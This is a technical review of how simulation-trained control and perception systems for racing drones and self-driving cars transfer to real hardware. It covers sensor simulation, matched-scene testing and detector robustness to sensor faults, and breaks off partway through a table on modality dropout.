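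The experiment changed the motors, the air and the sensors at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The paper also gives only one figure per controller, without the variation between flights, so small differences between the controllers may be due to chance. But the experiment shows that a controller can lose accuracy on real hardware even when it has no images to interpret.

### Swift and the need for outside measurements

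Racing drones have to handle both perception and control at high speed. In 2022, a drone system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races (Kaufmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swift won multiple heats and set the fastest time on an indoor track, with peak speeds of around 22 metres per second.

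Swift estimated its position with a stereo camera, motion sensors and a neural network that found the racing gates. Its developers trained a residual model of the drone's dynamics and a residual observation model for its perception. The observation model learns the typical errors in the drone's estimates of its position and speed by comparing those estimates with accurate outside measurements. Developers can then add similar errors in simulation, so that the policy practises with the kind of estimates it will receive in flight.

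A practical disadvantage of this approach is that Swift's developers needed a motion-capture system to supply the accurate measurements. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a later racing system that beat professional pilots in an arena with motion capture and was competitive against a champion in an arena without it. Because the opponents were different, the results do not show how much performance the drone lost without motion capture.

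### The 2025 races

In April 2025, the organisers of a drone race in Abu Dhabi banned all outside tracking. They supplied the drones, each with one camera and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Each race was two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres across. A team from Delft University of Technology, whose system Bahnam and colleagues describe, won both the time trial and a knockout tournament against human world champions.

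The Delft drone won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither human opponent recorded a finishing time. The official results list no time for either the drone or the pilot in the final, so the tournament provides no direct comparison of times from the same heat. The pilots it met in the semi-final and final took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in other heats, so the drone was clearly fast.

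The team separated control from perception during training. Guido de Croon, one of the developers, told Live Science for *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that they trained the control network in a physics simulator that did not simulate vision. On the real drone, separate software estimates position and speed from camera images and motion-sensor data, and the network acts on that estimate. Live Science also reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe using the known positions of the gates.

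The team tested six control networks in 100 simulated flights each, varying the drone's physical parameters by 30%. The simulated finishing times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes. All six networks finished about 90% of their simulated flights. In real flights, the most reliable network finished 38 of 43, while the faster one that won the time trial finished 5 of 7.

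The control network tolerated large errors in the simulated dynamics. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the simulated values by more than 30%, but the drone completed the course.

### What made the racing drones crash

The network that won the time trial crashed twice, both times because sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 g. The sensor's readings became wildly wrong, the position estimate then drifted from the drone's true position, and the drone hit a gate. The team changed the software to replace the measured acceleration with one calculated from the physics model whenever the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared.

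The drone had finished two of four flights before this change and finished all three afterwards. Seven flights are too few to prove much. Stronger evidence came from running the recorded sensor data from the crashes through the new software, which correctly tracked the drone's path into the gate. Because the flight and the sensor data were the same, the improvement must have come from the new way of estimating position.

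The camera caused other crashes. Its long cable bent under heavy acceleration and picked up electrical interference from nearby components. Across ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. One drone crashed when its camera failed completely in flight. Another flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. A third finished both laps with half of its images corrupted, helped by software that rejects implausible measurements.

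The camera's flexible mount caused a less obvious problem, since impacts and repairs changed the camera's angle. An error of 2 degrees makes a gate 10 metres away appear 35 centimetres from its true position, nearly half the distance from the centre of the opening to its edge. The team corrected the angle after a flight by comparing where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared, which required no outside measurements.

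Timing errors also matter at these speeds. The drone reached 28 metres per second, fast enough to travel nearly half a metre in 17 milliseconds. In a simulation where images arrived 17 milliseconds late, software that accounted for the delay reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

The Delft drone also crashed into another team's drone in a four-drone race because it could not detect other aircraft. It finished third.

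Competitors using the same supplied hardware flew at very different speeds. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry that reached 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial. The Delft drone's top speed on the course was 102 kilometres per hour, so the camera and motion sensors alone did not limit the slower drone's speed.

### The 2026 final

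A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026. He narrowly beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, according to the organisers' press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026). TII Racing had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds.

The score was 4–4 before the last race, according to the Arabic-language Khaleej Times report *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. The autonomous drone then hit a gate and could not recover. Neither account gives the cause of the collision, so it may have been a control error, a perception error or both.

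Aisha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher with the losing team, told Khaleej Times that lighting that was absent from the drone's training could affect its camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors and make it lose control. She said Kim had crashed during the contest and carried on, which her team's drone could not do.

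## How closely can simulated sensor data match real data for road vehicles?

The Delft racing drone learned to fly in a simulator that did not simulate vision, and developers of self-driving cars can do the same. Some driving simulators give the policy the position, size and speed of each nearby object. Others generate camera images, lidar scans or radar echoes, and the car's software has to find the objects in them, as it would on the road.

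In daylight and close to a route a car has already driven, some driving software plans almost as accurately from the best simulated images as from real ones, but other software does much worse. Night scenes, heavy rain and viewpoints far from the route are harder to reproduce.

### Training from a list of objects

Object lists take little computing power to produce, so a policy can practise on a lot of simulated driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used Apple's Gigaflow simulator to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days, on one computer with eight graphics processors. In self-play, copies of a single policy control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and the policy learns from all their experience. Each copy receives the positions, sizes, directions and speeds of nearby road users, along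 with points that mark lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights. The simulator adds some noise and hides some information, but it does not render images.

The finished policy beat the best specialised policies on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the team judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

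In longer simulated drives, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two figures are not really comparable, because for the long drives the team reduced the random disturbances used in training, set every road user to put safety first, and had them all run the same policy. The team did not drive a real car, and says sensing would need much closer modelling before the policy could be part of a working vehicle.

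A simulator that supplies an object list skips the step of recognising objects from sensor data. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at night, a simple simulator of this kind lists her as soon as the van no longer hides her. A camera-based detector might need another half second to recognise her, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres in that time. A policy trained on the list has never had to allow for this delay.

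The nuPlan and Waymax results partly answer this objection, because their object data came from real recordings and included hidden objects and missing traffic-light states. But labelling software can find an object it missed at first by searching later frames of the recording, which a moving car doesn't have yet.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for a car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They left the type of object out of the list because their car's perception software does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. On one test in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. CARLA supplied exact object data in this test, so poor sensing did not cause the low scores.

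Some problems came from how simulators represent the world. In the team's training simulator, the stop line at a red light crossed only the lane entering the junction, and one policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. CARLA represents a lamp post as a box that can extend over the road. The team also had to vary the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without including the change in the policy's input. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

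A policy can also depend on a view that no real sensor provides. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes driving policies that learn from CARLA's complete bird's-eye view, which includes areas a real car's sensors could not reach. According to the paper, such a policy fails when loaded directly onto a real vehicle, both because the view is different and because the vehicle responds differently to commands.

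Researchers have recently tried a compromise between lists and realistic images. In *Pictura*, Yin et al. (2026) draw simple boxes and lanes from the driver's viewpoint because realistic renderers are too slow for the many parallel worlds that self-play needs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains policies on simple perspective images. These images can show one vehicle hiding another, but not headlight glare or a dirty lens.

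Whether these omissions matter depends on what the simulator is used for. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said a simulator can be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

### Cameras

To simulate a camera, a graphics program first calculates how much light reaches each pixel. A sensor model then converts the light into the numbers that a real camera chip would produce. If the simulator skips the second stage, every image is clean and evenly exposed.

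Exposure is a particular problem at night. *ISETHDR* (2024) compares simulated images with photographs of a night scene in which headlights shine from behind a cyclist and a motorcyclist. At an exposure of 5 milliseconds, both riders are hard to see. At 40 milliseconds they are brighter, but the headlight flare has spread and covers a significant part of them. The simulated flare was very similar in size to the real flare, though the comparison was by eye and used a phone camera.

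Long exposures also blur moving objects. A car crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 60 centimetres during a 40-millisecond exposure. *GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for legged robots, imitates this blur by drawing several images along the camera's direction of motion and blending them.

Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If this takes 20 milliseconds, a car crossing the view at 15 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between the top row and the bottom row, and its upright edges lean in the image. A simulator that renders every row at the same instant leaves the edges upright, so its images give a detector no training on this distortion.

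Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, point out that automotive simulators lack the realistic errors that lenses add to images. They passed two simulated fisheye images through a mathematical model of a lens, so that sharpness varied between the centre and the edge. The optical software they used agreed closely with an industry-standard program, which supports the calculation but doesn't show that the resulting images resemble those from a particular car's camera.

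### Lidar

A lidar simulator follows each laser pulse along a straight line until it hits something, and records the distance. A real lidar also needs enough light to come back. For a matt surface wider than the beam, the returning power is roughly

$$P \propto \frac{\rho\cos\theta}{R^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $\theta$ is the angle at which the beam strikes it, measured from head-on, and $R$ is the distance. If a lidar can just detect a white car that reflects 80% of the light at 200 metres, it loses a black car that reflects 10% at about 71 metres. A simulator that ignores reflectivity shows both cars at 200 metres.

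*LiDARsim* (2020), an early attempt to build lidar simulation from real data, listed reflectivity and beam angle among the properties that simplified simulators left out. According to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), CARLA's lidar model now simulates weakened signals and lost points.

A laser beam also spreads as it travels. One that widens by 3 milliradians is 30 centimetres across at 100 metres, so it can hit both the edge of a car and the wall behind it. Some real instruments then report two distances, or a false one in between. HELIOS++, a laser surveying simulator described in *Mind the Domain Gap*, reproduces this by tracing several thinner rays inside each beam.

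Glass, wet roads and dark paint can also cause missing returns, which leave holes in particular parts of a scan. Deleting points evenly at random does not reproduce these holes. *DRUM* (2026) reports that programs trained on simulated scans often fail on real ones. It uses unlabelled real scans to make simulated scans more realistic, including the pattern of missing returns.

Bright reflections cause the opposite problem, because light from one point can spill onto neighbouring parts of the detector. *VisionSIM* (2026) reports measurements of this effect in a depth sensor that, like lidar, times reflected light. The developers switched off the sensor's own light source, aimed an infrared torch at the receiver and recorded how the light spread at 49 positions. They then calculated the spread at the positions in between.

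A simulated scan can have too many or too few points even when each point is accurate. The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance, so a car with 400 points at 20 metres has only 16 at 100. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) compares the number of points per object at each distance in real and simulated scans. This comparison can reveal a badly configured sensor, but it is not meant to predict how well a car will drive.

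*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) uses similar measurements to improve training data. The developers trained a detector for roadside lidar only on scans from a digital copy of a road junction. They used a few statistics from real data to correct the size of the simulated vehicles and the density of points in each small block of space. Earlier research had found that differences in vehicle size caused most of the gap between driving datasets from different places.

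### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance, direction and relative speed. The waves reflect strongly from metal barriers and walls, so an echo can reach the receiver by more than one path, an effect called multipath. If the signal travels straight to a car 40 metres away but one echo returns off a wall along a 46-metre path, the radar halves the total and reports a false second car at 43 metres, in the direction of the wall. Real radar data also contain clutter, which is unwanted echoes from the road surface, bridges and roadside objects.

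*RadarSplat* (2025) describes a trade-off in radar simulation between accuracy and computing time. The most accurate simulators solve Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but this takes too much computing for routine use. Ray tracing is faster and can reproduce how signals are blocked, weaken with distance and reach the sensor by indirect paths (multipath). However, it usually relies on hand-built scenes, and if a barrier is missing from the scene, the simulator can't reproduce the false car that reflections off it might create. *RadarSplat* reconstructs scenes from real radar recordings and models both noise and multipath. Earlier reconstruction methods typically kept only the strongest echoes, discarding much of the clutter that real software has to reject.

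Radars on other cars also cause false signals. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) simulates a six-lane highway where several vehicles transmit at once, including reflections from the walls and small errors in each radar's clock.

Labelled radar data are scarce, so even imperfect simulation is attractive. *RLM* (2025) uses a radar simulator inside CARLA to produce 879,383 radar frames with written descriptions, trains a model on them, and tests whether the training carries over to real radar data.

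### Three ways to make the data

A sensor model needs a scene as input. Developers can build the scene in a graphics engine or reconstruct it from a recorded drive. They can also have a generative model produce the sensor data directly.

| Method | What developers can change | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine | everything in the scene, and the viewpoint | materials, reflections, variety |
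| Neural rendering of a recorded drive | the car's path near the recorded route, and individual objects | views far from the route, glare, water spray, moving people |
| Generative world model | route, road layout, weather, and events that nobody recorded | accuracy is hard to check, and long scenes are hard to keep stable |

CARLA and similar simulators use graphics engines to draw scenes from digital models of roads, vehicles and people. Developers can place a child behind any parked car and get the exact position of everything in the scene. But artists have to make the models, and the practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* said that simulated materials and reflections can differ from real ones.

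*NeuralSRender* (2026) tests whether a video-generating model can make such scenes more useful. It compares detectors trained on ordinary CARLA images with detectors trained on realistic videos generated from the same scenes, testing both on real photographs. Training on the generated videos raised a standard detection score from 35.1 to 40.6, and the score for a second task, labelling every pixel, from 32.4 to 40.8. When only distance information guided the video generator, its videos were worse than the CARLA images for training detection, with a score of 30.9, but still better for pixel labelling, with a score of 37.4.

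**Neural rendering.** Developers can also reconstruct a scene from recordings made by a real car. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that gives the colour and opacity of each point in space. Gaussian splatting uses a large number of soft, coloured blobs instead. To draw a pixel, both methods add up the colours along a line from the camera:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

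Here $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th sample along the line, and the product is the share of that sample's light that passes through the samples in front of it. Training adjusts the colours and opacities until the drawn pixels match the recorded ones. Many combinations of colours and opacities can match the recording but look different from other viewpoints. If the car's camera recorded only the front of a parked van, the recording doesn't determine what the back looks like.

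Developers can edit a reconstruction if it stores moving objects separately from the background, as *Real2Sim* (2026) does. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes dragging objects to new positions and adding ones that were not in the recording.

A generative world model learns from a large collection of video how scenes look and change, then produces new ones. Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive environments. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar scans, and engineers can control it by changing the car's route, the positions of other road users, or a written description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo does not mention radar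 in the announcement, although its cars also carry it.

Waymo says that Gaussian splatting breaks down when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one, while its own model stays realistic. Such a model can fill in the unseen side of a van, but a plausible view may still be wrong, such as an empty road where there was a cyclist. Such an error need not matter in training, where both situations are worth practising. It matters more if engineers want to know whether the car could safely have kept going instead of yielding in a particular recorded event, which Waymo lists as one use of the model.

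The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer scenes, but says a more efficient version of the model can handle them.

### Testing with matched scenes

A useful way to test a simulator is to run the same perception or driving software on a real scene and on a simulated copy of it, then compare the outputs. This measures only the differences in sensor data that affect the software. It is more useful than judging how realistic the images look, as people often do, because a detector can depend on textures and edges that people hardly notice.

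Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They reconstructed drives with NeuRAD, then a leading NeRF method, but held some frames back. They then ran three object detectors and a road-marking mapper on both those frames and NeuRAD's versions of them. Agreement in the table measures how closely a program's outputs on the two sets of images match, out of 100.

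| Program | Score on real images | Score on rendered images | Drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (detector) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% | 46.3 |
| PETR (detector) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer (detector) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 (mapping) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16.3% | 71.8 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed about equally well on real images, but PETR's performance dropped twice as much on the rendered ones. A simulator's fidelity therefore depends on the software being tested. A detector can also score equally on real and rendered images while making different mistakes, so it is worth measuring separately how well its detections agree. If it finds 80 of 100 cars in the real images and 80 of the same 100 in the rendered ones, it may have found as few as 60 of them in both.

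These conditions were also favourable. Each viewpoint lay between frames that NeuRAD had trained on. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method could then handle lens flare and water spray. NeuRAD also treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

Moving the simulated car sideways from the recorded route lowered BEVFormer's agreement from 77.4 to 68.3 at 1 metre and 59.5 at 2 metres, even after extra training to help it cope with rendered images. There were no real photographs from the shifted positions, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar viewpoints rather than poor images. A test with the cameras turned by 90 degrees supports this, because extra training on rotated views raised MapTRv2's score from 5.2 to 17.3.

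The team also trained detectors on a mixture of real and rendered images. FCOS3D's score on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its score on real images fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.2. PETR's score on real images fell more, from 38.6 to 35.1. This training makes simulated tests more informative about the retrained detector, but it doesn't help developers whose cars use the original version.

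More recent reconstructions can come closer to real images. *DecoupleGS* (2026) compares four neural simulators using UniAD, a program that plans a car's path from camera images. With real images, UniAD's planned path differed from a reference path by 0.76 metres on average. With simulated images, the average error was 0.82 metres for DecoupleGS's own simulator and 0.94, 1.02 and 1.15 metres for the other three. The developers of the simulator with the lowest error ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even where the average errors are similar, UniAD may have planned different paths from the real and simulated images.

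The DecoupleGS test also measured time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit something if neither changed course or speed. The minimum was 3.5 seconds with real images but 2.4 seconds in the least accurate simulator, which made the planner look more dangerous than it was. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure that appears only in simulation a false alarm. It uses "false confidence" for the more serious error, in which a failure that would happen on the road does not appear in simulation.

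### Matching outputs for the wrong reason

Software can also produce the same output for a real image and its simulated version while relying on different parts of each. A steering program might use the lane markings in a real photograph but an odd pattern in the sky in the simulated version. If both lead to the same steering angle, comparing outputs won't reveal the problem, and the program may steer wrongly in the next scene.

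Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such cases. They took 96 real road images and had ten image generators produce a synthetic version of each. They then tested three programs, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the program's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map $M$ of the evidence that the program relied on. The difference between the real and synthetic maps is

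$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(M_{\text{real},p} - M_{\text{syn},p}\right)^2$$

where $p$ runs over the $n$ cells of a coarse grid.

In 426 of 2,880 combinations of image, generator and program (about 15%), the appearance and output seemed faithful, but the program relied on noticeably different evidence. The team found these cases by ranking the combinations against one another, which can flag some cases even in a good simulator, so the 15% is not a failure rate. On 60 further images from other scenes, agreement between outputs was almost uncorrelated with the difference between maps. When the team planted a known false cue in a test, the maps revealed it, but comparing outputs did not.

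Both the appearance of generated images and a program's output on them can be misleading guides to how well the images match real data. One generator produced visibly bad images, with a similarity score of 0.25 against their target images, compared with 0.59 for the basic generator. Yet the drivable areas that the program marked in these images overlapped by 58% with those it marked in the real photographs, compared with 38% for the basic generator. The overlap may be high because the program tends to mark the lower middle of any picture as road, even when the picture is poor.

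The maps are not fully reliable either, since a second way of calculating them ranked the generators differently for steering and lane lines. Safaei and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. They compared which parts of the image a program used, while Lindström and colleagues compared what a detector found. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with Lindström and colleagues' finding that two measures of visual similarity, FID and LPIPS, tracked detector agreement well.

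### What matched scenes leave out

A perfect match may be too strict a standard, because real sensors also differ from one another. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that BEVFormer performs worse on simulated data than on real data, mostly because the sensor data differ and less because the surroundings do. It notes that similar losses occur between two real cars with different sensors, even at the same junction. A useful comparison would therefore include a second real car, to show how much of the loss is due to simulation.

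Most of these tests also use a fixed series of images, whereas a moving car's decisions affect what its camera records next. If the policy steers half a metre to the left, no real photograph matches the car's new position. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a driving policy that its developers adapted in 719 reconstructed scenes and tested in 433 others, with the policy steering. A run scores zero if the car strays 4 metres or more outside the route corridor. The policy may therefore receive images from well beyond the 2 metres at which Lindström and colleagues measured a clear loss, although they used different rendering software.

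Developers can check a simulated drive against a real one along the same route. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a steering program's real drive along a public street with a plain simulation and a neural reconstruction of that street. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares camera and lidar data from real, simulated and mixed runs at points where the vehicle was in the same position.

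Few studies trace how differences between simulated and real sensor data affect driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Those 61 do not necessarily show that a fault in the simulated data caused a change in the driving.

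## What happens when a sensor fails or part of the input is missing?

Sensors on a moving vehicle can break, get dirty or lose their connection. Many driving networks then do much worse than their remaining sensors would allow, because they were trained only on complete data. Switching sensors off at random during training can recover much of this loss when a sensor stops sending data, but a sensor that keeps sending wrong readings is harder to handle.

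### Kinds of fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions of fault, error and failure from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a loose lidar connector is a fault. If the software then computes a distance of zero to the car ahead, that is an error, and if the vehicle can no longer follow the car safely, that is a failure. Perception researchers usually use "fault" more loosely, for anything that corrupts a reading, including rain.

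The table sorts faults by their effect on the readings.

| Fault | Lidar reading for a car 50 metres ahead | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | none, or zero | broken connector |
| Partial loss | too few points to recognise a car | mud on the cover, dark wet paint |
| Frozen data | 80 m, from a scan several seconds old | stuck data connection |
| Late data | 52 m, where the car was a moment ago | overloaded cable or computer |
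| Bias | 52 m every time | calibration drift as the sensor warms up |
| Noise | anywhere from 47 to 53 m | faulty electronics |
| Misalignment | 50 m, but in a different direction from the camera's | mount knocked out of place |

A small misalignment can cause a large error in where objects appear. If a lidar turns by 3 degrees on its mount, a car 50 metres away appears 2.6 metres to one side of its true position, which is more than the car's width.

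Possenti and colleagues sort faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The cause can determine which sensors fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail in 1% of driving hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 0.01% of hours. If half of the camera's failures come from strong light that also blinds the lidar, both fail in about 0.5% of hours, 50 times as often.

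### Why a network may treat a missing reading as a real one

Most networks expect a fixed number of input values. When a sensor delivers nothing, the software still has to fill in its values, often with zeros or with the last values it received. But zero can also be a real reading, such as a black pixel in a camera image or an empty patch of space in a lidar grid, so a failed lidar can produce almost the same input as an empty road. If the software repeats the last values instead, the input stays the same even when the surroundings change.

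A network trained only with working sensors has had no examples of a camera image full of cars paired with a blank lidar grid, so its training did not teach it to rely on the camera in that situation.

A simple calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program estimates the distance to a car by adding 0.8 times the lidar distance to 0.2 times the camera distance. With the car at 50 metres and both sensors working, the result is

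$$0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 50 = 50$$

If the lidar fails and reports zero, the result is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 50 = 10$$

The vehicle may then brake hard for a car that is still 50 metres away. It is more dangerous if the program replaces the missing lidar reading with the lidar's maximum range, say 200 metres, because the fused distance is then 170 metres and the vehicle may not brake when it should.

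The remedy is to leave out the missing sensor and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. If $w_i$ is the weight of sensor $i$, $d_i$ is its reading, and $m_i$ is 1 when the sensor works and 0 when it does not, then

$$d = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i m_i w_i}$$

With the lidar left out, this gives $0.2 \times 50 / 0.2 = 50$ metres. This estimate is only as accurate as the camera, and the program has to detect that the lidar has failed. A lidar frozen at 50 metres still gives a plausible reading, but if the car ahead slows and is now only 20 metres away, the original rule gives 44 metres.

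Real fusion networks combine thousands of intermediate values, called features, and the weights can change with the input, so nobody can predict the effect of a fault by simple multiplication. But they can make the same kind of mistake. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) defines a fusion fault as choosing a wrong sensor output when a correct one was available.

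### Detectors that could not work without lidar

Yu, Tao and colleagues tested how faulty sensors affect existing object detectors in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023). They used two public driving datasets, Waymo's and nuScenes, the second of which was recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They applied one simulated fault at a time to the whole test set and left the correct answers unchanged. The table shows the nuScenes results for two detectors that combine cameras and lidar. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

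| Condition | TransFusion | MVX-Net |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 61.0 |
| Half of the camera frames frozen | 65.9 | 48.3 |
| Only the front camera working | 64.4 | 17.5 |
| Half of the objects missing from the lidar scan | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Half of the lidar scans frozen | 33.4 | 35.2 |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees ahead | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| No lidar points at all | 0 | 0 |

Neither detector found anything without lidar, although all six cameras were still working. DETR3D, a detector that uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same scenes, so the images contained useful information that the fusion detectors did not use. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to designs that rely heavily on lidar. Some detectors, for instance, use the lidar points to select which parts of the images to process, so without those points they select none.

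Removing objects from only the lidar scan had a similar effect. Yu and colleagues deleted all the lidar points on about half of the objects, imitating a real case in which a black car in the rain returned almost no points. TransFusion's score fell by about half, even though the cameras still showed the objects.

TransFusion lost only 2.5 points without five of its cameras, which means those cameras had added little. A small loss does not necessarily show robustness, because a detector can tolerate the loss of a sensor that it hardly uses.

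How much performance drops also depends on the measure. With half of the lidar scans frozen, TransFusion's mean average precision fell by half, but its nuScenes detection score fell by only about a quarter, from 70.9 to 52.3. The nuScenes score also includes how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, direction and speed of the objects it finds.

### Camera and lidar faults together

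*MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors with faults in the cameras and lidar at once. It applied 16 faults and combinations of faults, each at three levels of severity, to nuScenes recordings. In the camera test, two, four or five of the six cameras stopped working. In the lidar test, 8, 16 or 20 of the 32 laser beams were missing, which also represents a switch to a cheaper lidar.

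The table gives nuScenes detection scores, averaged over the three levels. Each score is the detector's clean score multiplied by the percentage of it that the detector kept under the fault.

| Detector | No fault | Cameras lost | Lidar beams lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9 | 52.3 | 47.5 | 34.8 |
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 28.2 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 48.5 | 30.2 | 30.9 |
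| TransFusion | 70.8 | 50.7 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 42.8 | 31.3 | 23.4 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 46.1 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

Is-Fusion had the best score with healthy sensors, but CMT did better under each of these faults. Averaged over all 16 tests, CMT kept 67% of its healthy-sensor score and Is-Fusion kept 62%. A developer who chose a detector by its healthy-sensor score alone would have missed the most robust one.

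CMT kept 72% of its score without the cameras, 65% without the lidar beams, and 48% with both faults. Multiplying the first two figures gives 47%, so the combined faults did no more damage than the separate results would suggest.

BEVFusion's score fell by a third when it lost cameras while the lidar was working normally, but losing cameras didn't lower the score any further when lidar beams were also missing. Hao and colleagues also found no further drop when they combined camera faults with two other lidar faults. The network may stop using the cameras once the lidar data look unusual, or the tests may contain a mistake, so these odd results need an independent check.

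Cameras can matter more than lidar for mapping. Hao and colleagues also tested four programs that map lane lines, crossings and road edges. One of them, GeMap, kept 89% of its score when lidar beams were missing but only 46% when cameras failed. Snow was the worst fault for mapping, leaving all four programs with less than a quarter of their scores.

### Training with sensors removed

Developers can prepare a network for missing sensors by removing sensor data during training, a method called modality dropout. In each training example, the software keeps the data from all the sensors or removes one sensor's data at random, while the correct answer stays the same. If a network uses a camera and a lidar, and the software removes one half of the time, choosing the camera or lidar with equal probability, the network trains on both sensors in 50% of examples, on lidar alone in 25% and on the camera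 alone in 25%.

This works well only if the network can adjust to whichever sensors are working. Suppose the distance program from earlier can only multiply each reading by a fixed weight and add the results, with missing readings counted as zero. With the proportions above and two perfectly accurate sensors, the weights with the smallest average squared error are 0.6 and 0.6. The program then places a car that is 50 metres away at 60 metres when both sensors work and at 30 metres when only one does. Dropout has reduced the program's error with one sensor but introduced an error with two. A program that can rescale its weights to suit the working sensors gets 50 metres in every case.

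UniBEV, a detector that accepts input from cameras, lidar or both without retraining, rescales its weights this way in three steps (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023).

1. Similar networks convert the images and the lidar scan into two grids of features, both showing the surroundings from above. The grids have the same size and format.
2. For each kind of feature, the detector takes a weighted average of the two grids. It learned the weights in training, and they add up to 1 across the sensors that are working.
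3. A single detection network finds objects in the averaged grid. If only one sensor works, that sensor's grid gets the full weight.

Many other detectors place the two sets of features side by side. When a sensor is missing, they have to fill half of the detection network's input with zeros, which makes it very different from the usual input.

Wang and colleagues trained three fusion detectors with modality dropout and tested them on nuScenes. They also trained the two halves of UniBEV separately, as single-sensor detectors. The table shows mean average precision.

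| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
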